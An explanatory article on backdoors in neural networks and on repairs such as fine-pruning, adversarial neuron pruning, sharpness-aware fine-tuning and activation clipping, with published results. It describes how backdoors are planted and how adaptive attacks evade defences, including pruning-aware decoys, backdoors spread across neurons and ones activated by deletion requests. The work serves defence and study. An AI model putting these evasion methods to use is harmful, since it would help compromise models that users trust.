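# Backdoor repair in machine learning: practical heuristics and provable guarantees

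## What a backdoor repair has to achieve

A backdoor in a machine learning model is hidden behaviour that whoever planted it can trigger with chosen inputs, while the model works normally on all others. Most of these models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Because training is expensive, many organisations pay a service to do it, or download a trained network and adapt it. Either way, someone else has had a chance to tamper with the weights. The organisation can't easily tell whether this has happened, because nobody can work out from the weights what a network will do on every input.

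Backdoor repair is the attempt to make a backdoored model safe without first finding the backdoor. Most of the work consists of practical procedures that researchers have tested on models they backdoored themselves. A much smaller part consists of theorems about what a repair achieves regardless of what the attacker did, under assumptions about the model's task. Comparing the two requires defining what an attack is, who can carry it out, and what counts as undoing it.

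### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to find US traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. To plant a backdoor, they copied some of the training photographs and pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto the bottom of each sign. They relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs and added the copies to the training set. A network that fits the enlarged set has to learn both what the signs look like and that a stop sign with a yellow square counts as a speed limit.

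The backdoored network classified 89.3% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. It labelled 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Gu and his co-authors also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Although this was only one photograph, it shows that the attack can work outside digitally edited images.

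A backdoored network can be pictured as two networks side by side, one that classifies the sign and one that detects the sticker, with a final layer that overrides the first when the second detects the sticker. The attacker usually cannot add the second network and the final layer, because the customer specifies the architecture. Gu and colleagues showed that one ordinary network can do both jobs if it has the right weights. In the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network (the last of the layers that extract visual features), they found groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present.

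The sticker is the trigger, the pattern or change in an input that activates the backdoor. Formally, a function P assigns 1 to every input that carries the attacker's secret property and 0 to every other input. That property need not be a visible patch. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists faint patterns blended into the whole image, natural attributes such as a pair of glasses, and slight geometric warps. Some triggers differ from one input to the next.

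Clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) measure how well an attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model labels correctly, and the ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. For the traffic-sign network, clean accuracy was 89.3% and the ASR was 90.3%. A repair has to lower the ASR while keeping clean accuracy roughly the same.

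Neither ASR nor clean accuracy means much alone. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a model that gives the attacker's output on every input has a perfect ASR without recognising any trigger. Conversely, a repair can bring the ASR to zero by wrecking the network. Yet many papers report only one of the two numbers. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK*. About 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences were reported with an ASR, but only about 48% and 39% with a clean accuracy. The omission matters because, when the team reran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, all but one either left the ASR high or pushed clean accuracy towards zero.

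A repair succeeds when the model handles triggered inputs about as well as one that never had a backdoor, so the target for the ASR is not quite zero. In the BadNets experiments, the honest network's accuracy also fell, from 90.0% to 82.0%, on signs with the yellow square, presumably because a sticker makes any sign harder to read. Some of those mistakes will happen to match the answer an attacker wants. Clean accuracy is an average, so it can hide a larger drop in one class. The network backdoored with the yellow square lost only 0.7 points overall, but its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 82.9%.

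### Who plants the backdoor, and who has to deal with it

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker power by how much of the process the attacker controls.

The weakest attacker can only poison the training data, which means altering a small part of it. This takes very little access. For example, an attacker could put stickers on real stop signs and hope that a company photographs them for its next training set. The altered share is most often 1% or 5% in the literature. The attacker usually changes the labels too, as in BadNets. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct and only the inputs change, which makes the tampering harder to spot.

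Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the examples, and an attacker who controls the training can also add terms to it. Several attacks add a penalty that makes the network's internal response to triggered inputs resemble its response to clean ones, so that a defence that searches for a difference between the two finds little.

The strongest attacker sets the weights directly. Xu and Koffas describe an attack of this kind, DFBA, that requires no data or retraining. It builds a path through an already trained network from one neuron in each layer before the output.

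Sources classify these attacks differently. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) groups control of training and direct editing of weights together as supply-chain attacks, while *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, lists backdoor poisoning and supply-chain model poisoning as separate attacks. The BadNets attacker may use all three powers. Gu and his co-authors mostly poisoned the training data, but in some experiments on handwritten digits they also had to adjust training settings such as the step size, which an attacker limited to poisoning could not have done. The attacker's level of access matters for repair because a poisoner influences the weights only indirectly, through training on the poisoned data, and often leaves traces that the poisoner did not choose, whereas an attacker who sets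 the weights directly can also choose the traces. A repair that depends on such a trace may therefore work against poisoning but fail against a supply-chain attack.

The recipient of a model typically has a small set of clean labelled data and does not know the trigger, or whether there is one. A competent backdoor passes an accuracy test on held-out data because random test inputs almost never include the rare ones that activate it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that outsources its loan classifier to a dishonest supplier, who then sells applicants a way to get their loans approved by changing the last few digits of the amount requested. Suppose, for illustration, that one ordinary application in a million happens to carry the trigger. A test on 10,000 applications then has about a 1% chance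 of including even one, and one odd decision in 10,000 would pass for noise.

Defenders also differ in their access to the model. With white-box access they see its code and weights, and with black-box access they can only send it inputs and read the outputs. Repairs that delete neurons or retrain the network need white-box access. Abad and colleagues call a trusted holdout set of clean data a standard assumption, but it may not hold. *DeBackdoor* (2025) considers a developer who has only a few clean samples and black-box access to one untrusted model, both from the same party. A defender with plenty of trusted data and computing power can train a new model from scratch instead of repairing the old one, so a repair is worth having only if it takes much less data and computing power than that.

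### Detecting, flagging, reconstructing, removing

The word "defence" covers four different tasks, and success at one of them need not bring success at another.

Model detection classifies a whole model as backdoored or clean. The owner can discard a backdoored model, but that doesn't help if they need it. Input detection works while the model is in use and flags individual inputs that seem to carry a trigger. The backdoor stays in the model, so the filter has to catch every attempt to exploit it.

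Reconstruction, or trigger inversion, tries to recover the trigger. Neural Cleanse introduced the idea. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the others, it is probably the attacker's target, and the patch is an estimate of the trigger. The defender can then retrain the model to ignore the patch. Reconstruction can therefore serve both detection and removal, but Xu and Koffas note that nothing guarantees that the recovered trigger is the true one. Searching for small patches also works poorly against triggers that are not patches, such as a slight warping of the whole image.

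Backdoor repair, or removal, means changing the model, or the way it produces its answers, so that the trigger no longer works. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing the trigger from removing the behaviour without identifying it. This distinction matters because a positive or negative result about one does not automatically apply to the other. A defender might fail completely to work out the trigger rule and still remove its effect.

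*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a backdoor can be removed without first being detected, contrary to a common assumption and to how Abad and colleagues describe removal. It compares this to washing hands, an analogy it credits to Or Zamir. People cannot see the germs on their hands, but washing removes any that are present and does no harm if there are none. This matters because the 2022 paper on planting backdoors had already proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient algorithm. If removal required detection, those backdoors could not be removed.

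A trigger-agnostic repair is a defence that a user applies without knowing the trigger, or whether there is one. Users will sometimes apply it to clean models, so it is suitable for routine use, like hand-washing, only if it does little damage to those models. Abad and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed did not discuss how the proposed defence affects a clean model.

### Some attacks and all attacks

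Suppose a hypothetical paper reports that a repair reduced ASR from 97% to 3% on the attacks tested. This means that the trigger seldom worked on the repaired model for those attacks, with the networks and datasets used. In the review by Abad and colleagues, defences were typically tested against one to five attacks, most commonly BadNets and Blended, a similar attack from the same year. The newest of the five most-used attacks dated from 2021. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images. A repair supported by this kind of evidence is a heuristic. It may be an excellent one, but the evidence doesn't rule out a model on which it fails.

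A guarantee has a different form: for every model with error below a stated bound, including models nobody has built yet, the repair returns a safe model or a safe answer. Goldwasser and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, reach this form by defining a backdoor very broadly. Any task has many possible models whose error on ordinary data is at most some small number ε₀, and they define a backdoor as any procedure that picks one of these models with bad intent. The definition does not mention triggers, poisoning or training procedures, so a theorem that covers all models with error at most ε₀ covers every way of planting a backdoor in one of them. "Safe" also needs a formal definition. Roughly, the result must be essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

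The guarantee has two conditions. First, the suspect model's error must be at most ε₀, which the defender can check with a number of random labelled examples proportional to 1/ε₀². Second, the correct labels must be close to a function of a special kind, such as a linear one. The defender generally has to assume this second condition, and the guarantee does not apply if it is false. The theorem therefore covers all attackers but only on a narrow range of tasks, while the experiments cover a few attackers, some of them on the kinds of networks people actually use.

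How much the gap matters depends on the attacker. Test results tend to carry over to new cases that resemble the old ones. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to survive it, deliberately picks a case that does not resemble them. This kind of attacker is realistic because researchers publish their defences. STRIP, for example, is an input filter that perturbs an incoming image in many ways and raises an alarm if the model's predictions vary too little, the usual sign that a trigger is controlling them. It does well against standard attacks. According to *TED-LaST* (2025), however, an adaptive attacker can design the backdoor so that predictions vary about as much on triggered inputs as on clean ones, which leaves the filter little basis for telling them apart.

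How well a repair appears to work also depends on which attacks it is tested against. Xu and Koffas ran 12 known attacks against 17 defences and found that the defences that work on the weights, by pruning neurons or by further training, dealt with those attacks well, including attacks designed to be hard to see in the images or in the network's internal responses. The same paper then presents a new attack that spreads the backdoor across many neurons during training, so that none stands out. This attack survived the weight-based defences better than any of the 12.

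The natural response is to test defences against adaptive attackers, though Abad and colleagues found that such attackers were considered for only about 58% of the defences they reviewed. These tests are much more informative than another run against BadNets, but they cover only the adaptive attacks that the testers thought of, and the testers are often the people who designed the defence. A theorem about every model below the error bound also covers adaptive attackers, provided it applies to the task, because the buyer will reject any model that doesn't have low error on ordinary data.

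## Fine-pruning: removing neurons that clean data leave idle

Fine-pruning is one of the earliest repairs for backdoored networks, and new attack papers still test against it. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the BadNets finding that some neurons activate only when the trigger is present. If those neurons stay idle on clean inputs, a defender can delete them without knowing the trigger and lose little clean accuracy. The paper also describes an adaptive attack that defeats pruning, and adds a second step to the repair in response.

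### Deleting the least active neurons

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function. In the networks that Liu and colleagues tested, this function is the ReLU, which outputs zero whenever the result is negative. When a neuron outputs zero for a given network input, it is dormant and has no effect on later layers.

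The defender runs clean data through the network and records each neuron's average output, or activation. They then delete neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average, and measure accuracy on clean data after each deletion. They stop when accuracy falls below a preset threshold. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, where deletions change the network's behaviour most.

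In the cases where pruning worked, the first neurons deleted responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The next neurons responded only to the trigger, and deleting them lowered the ASR while clean accuracy held. After that, pruning removed neurons that clean inputs activate, and accuracy began to drop. A defender without the trigger cannot measure the ASR, so this drop in accuracy is the only available sign that pruning has gone far enough. The method assumes that the trigger and clean inputs activate different neurons. If they activate the same ones, accuracy drops before the backdoor is gone.

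Liu and colleagues reproduced three published attacks. A face-recognition network, trained on images of 1,283 people, identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A spoken-digit network labeled each digit as the next one up when the recording contained a certain noise. A traffic-sign network misclassified signs that had a Post-it note on them. The traffic-sign attack had no target label, so any mistake counted as a success. Its attack success rate was one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs.

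When neurons were pruned until clean accuracy had dropped by about 4%, the ASR fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The ASR fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned. These networks evidently had much spare capacity, which allowed them to learn a backdoor as well as the normal task.

### The pruning-aware attack and the case for fine-tuning

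An attacker who expects pruning can make the network handle clean and triggered inputs with the same small group of neurons. The remaining neurons stay idle on every input and serve as decoys, so the defender deletes them first and the backdoor remains. Liu and colleagues built such a network for each of the three tasks. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs.

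Pruning failed on all three. The face network's ASR fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. Reducing the speech backdoor's ASR to 13% now lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before. For traffic signs, the ASR stayed high while accuracy fell. The separation in the original attacks was therefore a by-product of ordinary training, and a backdoor can work without it. A trigger can suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or make a shared neuron respond more strongly than clean inputs do.

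Liu and colleagues responded by adding fine-tuning, which briefly trains the received network further on clean data. Fine-tuning alone has the opposite weakness to pruning. Gradient descent adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, but leaves a neuron's weights unchanged if no training input activates it. Clean data should therefore leave an ordinary backdoor's idle neurons as they were. In the pruning-aware attack, however, clean inputs activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so fine-tuning can change them. Pruning first and then fine-tuning is meant to deal with both cases. It is also fast. The networks converged within minutes, whereas training AlexNet, the architecture of the speech network, from scratch can take more than six days.

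| Task and attack | Clean accuracy, no repair | ASR, no repair | ASR, fine-tuning only | ASR, fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, original | 97.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 97.7% |
| Speech, original | 99.0% | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 98.8% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8% | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% | 98.6% |
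| Traffic signs, original | 84.9% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 87.3% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 82.0% | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 87.4% |

Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points. Two results don't fit the explanation well. If fine-tuning leaves idle neurons unchanged, it should have failed against the original face backdoor, but it removed that backdoor completely. Presumably some clean faces activated the relevant neurons, or the changes to other neurons were enough. In the speech task, fine-tuning alone did worse against the pruning-aware attack than against the original one, although the explanation predicts the opposite.

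Liu and colleagues also modelled the speech task as a game in which the defender's score is clean accuracy minus attack success rate. Fine-pruning scores 0.968 against the original attack and 0.986 against the pruning-aware one, while fine-tuning scores 0.555 and 0.468, so fine-pruning is the better choice whichever attack the defender faces. But the game includes only these two attacks, and neither was designed to survive fine-pruning, since the pruning-aware attack adapts only to the pruning step.

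Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose. If those weights are close to a local minimum of the clean loss (a setting of the weights that no small change improves) where the backdoor still works, fine-tuning will settle there and the backdoor will survive. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee that an attacker wouldn't find such weights, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues later proved that an attacker can make backdoors that survive gradient descent. In their 2018 paper, Liu and colleagues suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise must erase any backdoor, since in the limit the defender is training from scratch, but they didn't establish how much is enough.

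### Pruning the neurons that are easiest to disturb

Average activation is a crude way to choose which neurons to delete. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) choose them by sensitivity. Their method, ANP, searches for the combination of small percentage changes to each neuron's weights and bias that most worsens the model's performance on clean data.

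Let L be the loss on the clean data, w the weights and b the biases. The lists δ and ξ contain one number per neuron, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights or bias by that neuron's number. The most damaging disturbance solves

max L((1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b), with every entry of δ and ξ between −ε and ε,

where ε limits the size of the changes. With ε = 0.4, for example, a neuron's weights can grow or shrink by up to 40%.

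Wu and Wang tried this on one clean network and two backdoored ones. The same ε caused more errors in the backdoored networks, and most of the wrong answers were the attacker's target label, even though no input carried a trigger. Their explanation is that a backdoor neuron is dormant on clean inputs, but a modest change to its weights or bias can switch it on, making the network behave as if the trigger were present. A defender can therefore activate the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

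To decide which neurons to remove, ANP gives each one a mask value m between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and solves

min over m of [α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)],

where the inner maximum again runs over all δ and ξ within ±ε. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate on clean data, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst disturbance. The number α sets the balance between them. Wu and Wang used α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4, and deleted every neuron whose mask ended below 0.2. They did no fine-tuning. ResNet-18, the network in their main tests, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so ANP has few numbers to fit and can work with little data.

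With 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, ANP reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Fine-pruning with the same images left an average ASR of 21.3%. Its ASR was 65.4% for Blended, whose trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. ANP reduced the ASR for Blended to 0.5% by deleting only 233 neurons.

ANP assumes that small changes set off backdoor neurons more easily than other neurons, and that the network can classify clean inputs without them. It doesn't require them to have the lowest activation or to sit in the last convolutional layer. Clean networks also contain some sensitive neurons, so the settings matter. In the main tests, ANP searched for the worst disturbance in a single step. When Wu and Wang gave it ten steps at ε = 0.4, the ASR for Blended rose from 0.5% to 31.3%. They suggest that with so large a budget, many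 benign neurons become sensitive too, and the backdoor neurons no longer stand out. At ε = 0.1, ten steps instead cut the ASR from 65.2% to 0.9%. A defender can't check which case applies without the trigger. Wu and Wang propose tuning the settings on a known attack such as BadNets, which works if the real backdoor behaves similarly.

### Making fine-tuning move the right weights

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, kept all the neurons and changed the fine-tuning. To see why plain fine-tuning fails, they first fine-tuned a network with a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 5% of the clean training images. The ASR fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The weights had hardly changed, because the network already fitted the clean images well and the gradients were tiny. The gradients were no larger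 for the neurons most involved in the backdoor, which Zhu and colleagues identified for this analysis by comparing activations on clean and triggered images. Liu and colleagues had described this difficulty in general terms, noting that the weights the attacker supplies are already close to a minimum of the clean loss.

One remedy is to take larger steps. In Wu and Wang's experiments, doubling the step size of plain fine-tuning lowered the average ASR from 12.4% to 3.0%, but also doubled the loss of clean accuracy, from 3.5 to 7.0 points. With only 500 images, the network cannot properly relearn the useful features that large steps destroy.

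Zhu and colleagues wanted large changes only where the backdoor was. They had noticed that neurons involved in the backdoor tend to have large weights, which presumably let the trigger's signal override the others. Their method, FT-SAM, adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that looks for weights around which the loss stays low in every direction, instead of weights that are good only at a single point. It solves

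min over w of max L(w + v), where v satisfies √(Σ (vᵢ/wᵢ)²) ≤ ρ.

Here v is a disturbance added to the weights, and ρ limits its size. Because the limit divides each vᵢ by wᵢ, a weight of 2 can move ten times as far as a weight of 0.2 and count equally toward the limit. At each step, FT-SAM estimates the worst v from the gradient g. The disturbance to weight i is proportional to wᵢ²gᵢ, so large weights move most. FT-SAM then computes a new gradient at w + v and uses it to update the original weights. The network no longer fits the clean data well at w + v, so the new gradient is large enough to move the weights away from the attacker's minimum. Zhu and colleagues found that these gradients were larger for the neurons most involved in the backdoor, and that the largest weights shrank most.

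They compared the methods on ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, and gave each method 5% of the clean training data. The averages were as follows.

| Repair | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: ASR | Tiny ImageNet: clean accuracy | Tiny ImageNet: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 95.7% | 56.4% | 89.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.8% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 41.8% |
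| Fine-pruning | 92.1% | 21.7% | 48.2% | 21.0% |
| ANP | 90.8% | 30.1% | 42.3% | 14.1% |
| FT-SAM | 92.1% | 2.5% | 52.2% | 1.2% |

FT-SAM has by far the lowest ASR on both datasets, although it lowers clean accuracy by about four points on Tiny ImageNet. With only 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, its ASR stayed below 5% for every attack.

ANP does much worse here than in its own paper. Wu and Wang reported an ASR of 0.3% for SIG, an attack with a faint striped trigger and correct labels, while Zhu and colleagues measured 97.2% after ANP. For Blended, the figures are 0.5% and 57.4%. Zhu and colleagues gave ANP five times as many clean images, so a lack of data cannot explain the difference. The networks were slightly different versions of ResNet-18, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that the best pruning threshold varies between attacks. The figures for FT-SAM also come from its designers, so they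 call for the same caution until other teams repeat them on other networks.

FT-SAM depends on a link between large weights and the backdoor, which Zhu and colleagues observed in these attacks but did not prove for others. An attacker who controls the training might avoid creating that link. Xu and Koffas's spread-out backdoor lacks the kind of signal that all these repairs use to find their targets. The same objection applies to *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning* (2024) and to methods that rank neurons by a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much a neuron can amplify a change in its input.

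Zhu and colleagues' experiments also test whether the pruning step in fine-pruning is still useful. On their network, pruning without fine-tuning left the ASR for BadNets at 97.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 82.5%. BadNets is not designed to evade pruning, so the separation that Liu and colleagues found in three older networks seems not to hold here even for an ordinary attack. Fine-tuning after pruning lowered the ASR to 0.8%, but fine-tuning alone had already lowered it to 1.7%. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning step with FT-SAM, pruning first gave a higher ASR than FT-SAM alone for six of the eight attacks. The largest gap was for a clean-label attack, where the ASR was 33.8% with pruning and 3.5% without. Pruning did less harm when the neurons were chosen with ANP. On this evidence, most of the repair comes from the fine-tuning, and deleting idle neurons beforehand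 can make it less effective.

### Results against attacks from 2025 and 2026

Several recent attacks use machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR give people a right to have their data deleted, so a company that trains on users' data may have to offer unlearning. An attacker who contributed data can then change the model after delivery by asking the company to delete some of that data.

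*Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used this to remove a backdoor once it had served its purpose. On CIFAR-10, the deletion request reduced the ASR from 98.4% to 25.1%, so a later inspection would find much less. While the backdoor was active, fine-pruning could not remove it without a sharp loss of clean accuracy. Both the ASR and clean accuracy stayed high over a wide range of pruning, then fell sharply together.

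Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern with their pruning-aware attack, but Song and colleagues didn't design theirs to share neurons. The pattern may arise partly because their attack is clean-label. Every poisoned image belongs to the target class, so the network can learn the trigger as one more feature of that class, mixed with the genuine ones. Older results only partly support this explanation. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, fine-pruning left one clean-label attack with an ASR of 78.7% but reduced SIG, which is also clean-label, to 7.1%.

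Other attacks use unlearning to activate a backdoor. The poisoned data contain some examples that link the trigger to the target label and others that suppress this link, so the trigger rarely works until suppressing examples are deleted. In *ReVeil*, Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2025) used this method to reduce the ASR of a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 17.7% before activation, with no loss of clean accuracy, and evaluated the attack against three detection methods. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) raised the ASR on the same dataset from 28.3% to 92.7% with a request to delete only unaltered images. They tested three defences, but not fine-pruning.

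Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, did test fine-pruning on a backdoor of this type. In their attack, the attacker keeps all labels correct and requests the deletion only of examples they supplied, so the request looks legitimate. Deleting 250 examples raised the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 12.7% to 87.9%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 83.2%, but Zhao and colleagues report a comparable fall after deleting the same number of clean examples, so the drop in accuracy would not reveal the attack.

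Before the deletion, the ASR was low and stayed low during fine-pruning. After the deletion, it stayed high over a wide range of pruning and fell clearly only when clean accuracy had also dropped substantially. A company that repairs the dormant model on delivery is therefore working on a network whose backdoor hardly functions yet, and good test results at that point are weak evidence of how the model will behave after a deletion request. The 2018 paper did not address this timing problem.

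These results bear more on pruning than on the complete repair. Song and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both describe fine-pruning as removing neurons that are inactive on clean data, and they report how the ASR changes as more neurons are removed. Liu and colleagues had shown in 2018 that pruning alone can fail in this way, so they added fine-tuning. The separate tests before and after deletion also don't show what happens when a company fine-prunes the dormant model first and receives the deletion request later. Fine-pruning might weaken the hidden link between trigger and label, or it might leave the link intact, so that carrying out the request would still activate the backdoor.

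## Activation clipping: limiting how strongly neurons respond

Activation clipping caps a neuron's output without changing the network's weights. If the cap is 5 and the neuron would have output 40, the next layer receives 5. Outputs below the cap pass through unchanged. Pruning, by contrast, either keeps a neuron or deletes it, and neither works well when clean images and the trigger activate the same neuron.

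### Why triggers tend to produce large activations

A triggered image still shows its original subject, so the trigger has to outweigh the evidence for the correct class. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, work out by how much in a simple model. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. In a linear model, the score of class c for an image x is w_c · x, where w_c is a list of weights. Suppose that after training, the labelled class of every training image leads all others by at least τ. Take a clean image x from class s, and a poisoned copy with the trigger v added and the label changed to the target t. Then

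(w_s − w_t) · x ≥ τ and (w_t − w_s) · (x + v) ≥ τ.

Adding the two inequalities gives

(w_t − w_s) · v ≥ 2τ.

The trigger must shift the balance by at least 2τ, with τ to cancel the correct class's lead and another τ to give the target the same lead. The same calculation applies to the last layer of any network whose last layer is linear, if v is the trigger's change to the activations entering that layer.

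In practice the shift is often larger, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Photographs of birds differ from one another, but every poisoned image carries the same pattern, so the network learns to respond to that pattern unusually strongly. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* had reported an early form of this finding in 2020. It compared several measures of activation and found that the largest single value best separated triggered images from clean ones.

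*UNIT* (Cheng, Shen et al., 2024) compared neurons' responses to 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images in networks backdoored with eleven different attacks. The comparison used the 1% of neurons in one layer of each network that mattered most for triggered images. In the backdoored networks, these neurons' activations were much higher for triggered images than for clean ones, while in a clean network they were similar for both.

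The inequality above constrains a total, not the output of any single neuron. Suppose a neuron adds its output directly to the target class's score, and the correct class otherwise leads by 20. The neuron peaks at 4 on clean data but at 40 under the trigger, which is enough to make the model predict the target class. Capping the neuron at 5 prevents this. But if the attacker spreads the signal over ten neurons that output 4 each, the total is still 40 and no neuron reaches the cap of 5, so clipping does nothing. The defender would have to lower all ten caps below 2, which would also cut off responses to clean images.

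### Choosing the caps from clean images

MM-BD is mainly a method for detecting backdoored models, but it includes a clipping step as a repair. The defender wants the lowest caps that the network can tolerate. If z_l is the list of caps for layer l, the problem is to

minimise Σ ‖z_l‖₂, subject to at least 95% accuracy on the clean images,

where ‖z_l‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared caps. Accuracy changes in jumps, which gradient descent cannot follow, so Wang and colleagues minimise a smoother quantity instead:

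average of (clipped score − original score)² + λ Σ ‖z_l‖₂.

The average over all clean images and classes keeps the clipped network's scores close to the original ones. This assumes that the backdoor has hardly affected the original scores on clean inputs. The procedure adjusts λ automatically to keep accuracy above 95%. Neurons that apply the same filter at different positions in the image form a channel and share one cap, so there are few caps to fit.

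With 20 clean CIFAR-10 images per class, clipping worked on four of the five triggers that Wang and colleagues tried: a single altered pixel, a BadNets patch, a single-colour patch and a blended patch. Their average attack success rates (ASRs) fell from above 90% to between 1.8% and 12.2%, and clean accuracy dropped from about 91% to between 87% and 91%. The fifth trigger, a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, kept an ASR above 99%. Its activations were only slightly higher than those of clean images, so the caps reduced them very little. Fine-pruning the clipped network brought the ASR close to zero for the other four triggers, but not for the chessboard.

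The same researchers changed the objective in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023). Instead of penalising high caps, they penalise a large margin, which is the lead of one class over the runner-up. With f_c for the original score of class c and f̄_c for the clipped score, the new objective is to minimise

average of (f̄_c(x) − f_c(x))² + λ · average over c of max over x of [f̄_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of f̄_k(x)].

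The first average uses clean images, but the maximum in the second term runs over all possible images. The algorithm starts from random pixels and changes them to increase the lead of class c. It then adjusts the caps to shrink the leads it has found, and repeats. This method targets the combined effect of many neurons, which matters if no single activation looks extreme. It takes about 274 seconds per network, compared with 25 for the earlier version.

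With 50 clean images per class, the ASRs on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Trigger | No repair | 2022 clipping | 2023 clipping | 2023 clipping with input detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.3% | 81.8% | 26.2% | 0.5% |
| BadNets patch | 99.4% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Blended patch | 95.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Image warping | 96.3% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Different for each image | 94.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
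| Patch with correct labels | 94.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The new objective clearly helps with the chessboard and warping triggers and makes little difference for the others. Even for the chessboard, the standard deviation is 36 points, so the repair must have worked on some networks and failed on others. Clean accuracy after the 2023 clipping was between 86% and 89% on the backdoored networks. On clean networks it fell from 91.4% to 87.5%, a noticeable loss for a defender who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor.

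The last column shows results for MMDF, an extended method that runs both the original and clipped networks. For each input, it measures how much clipping shrinks the lead of the class the original network chose. If the lead shrinks far more than it normally does for clean images, MMDF flags the input and can either reject it or return the clipped network's best answer other than the original choice. A flagged image therefore can't receive the attacker's label if the original network chose that label, so the low ASRs mostly measure how well the detector works. By the same rule, a clean image flagged by mistake gets a wrong answer whenever the original answer was right.

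Cheng and colleagues return to plain clipping in UNIT, but fit the caps more closely. They minimise

classification loss of the clipped network + α Σ caps.

The defender sets a limit on the loss of clean accuracy, 2 points by default. After each step, the algorithm checks accuracy on held-out clean images, then doubles α if the loss is within the limit and halves it otherwise. Fifty steps are usually enough, and the whole procedure takes about 20 seconds.

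Cheng and colleagues tested whether this fitting is necessary by applying one rule to all neurons in a network backdoored with the DFST attack. Caps at 3.5 standard deviations above each neuron's clean average gave an ASR of 20% and clean accuracy of 90%. Caps at 1.5 standard deviations lowered the ASR to 4% but also cut clean accuracy to 40%. UNIT also reached an ASR of 4%, with clean accuracy of 91.6%.

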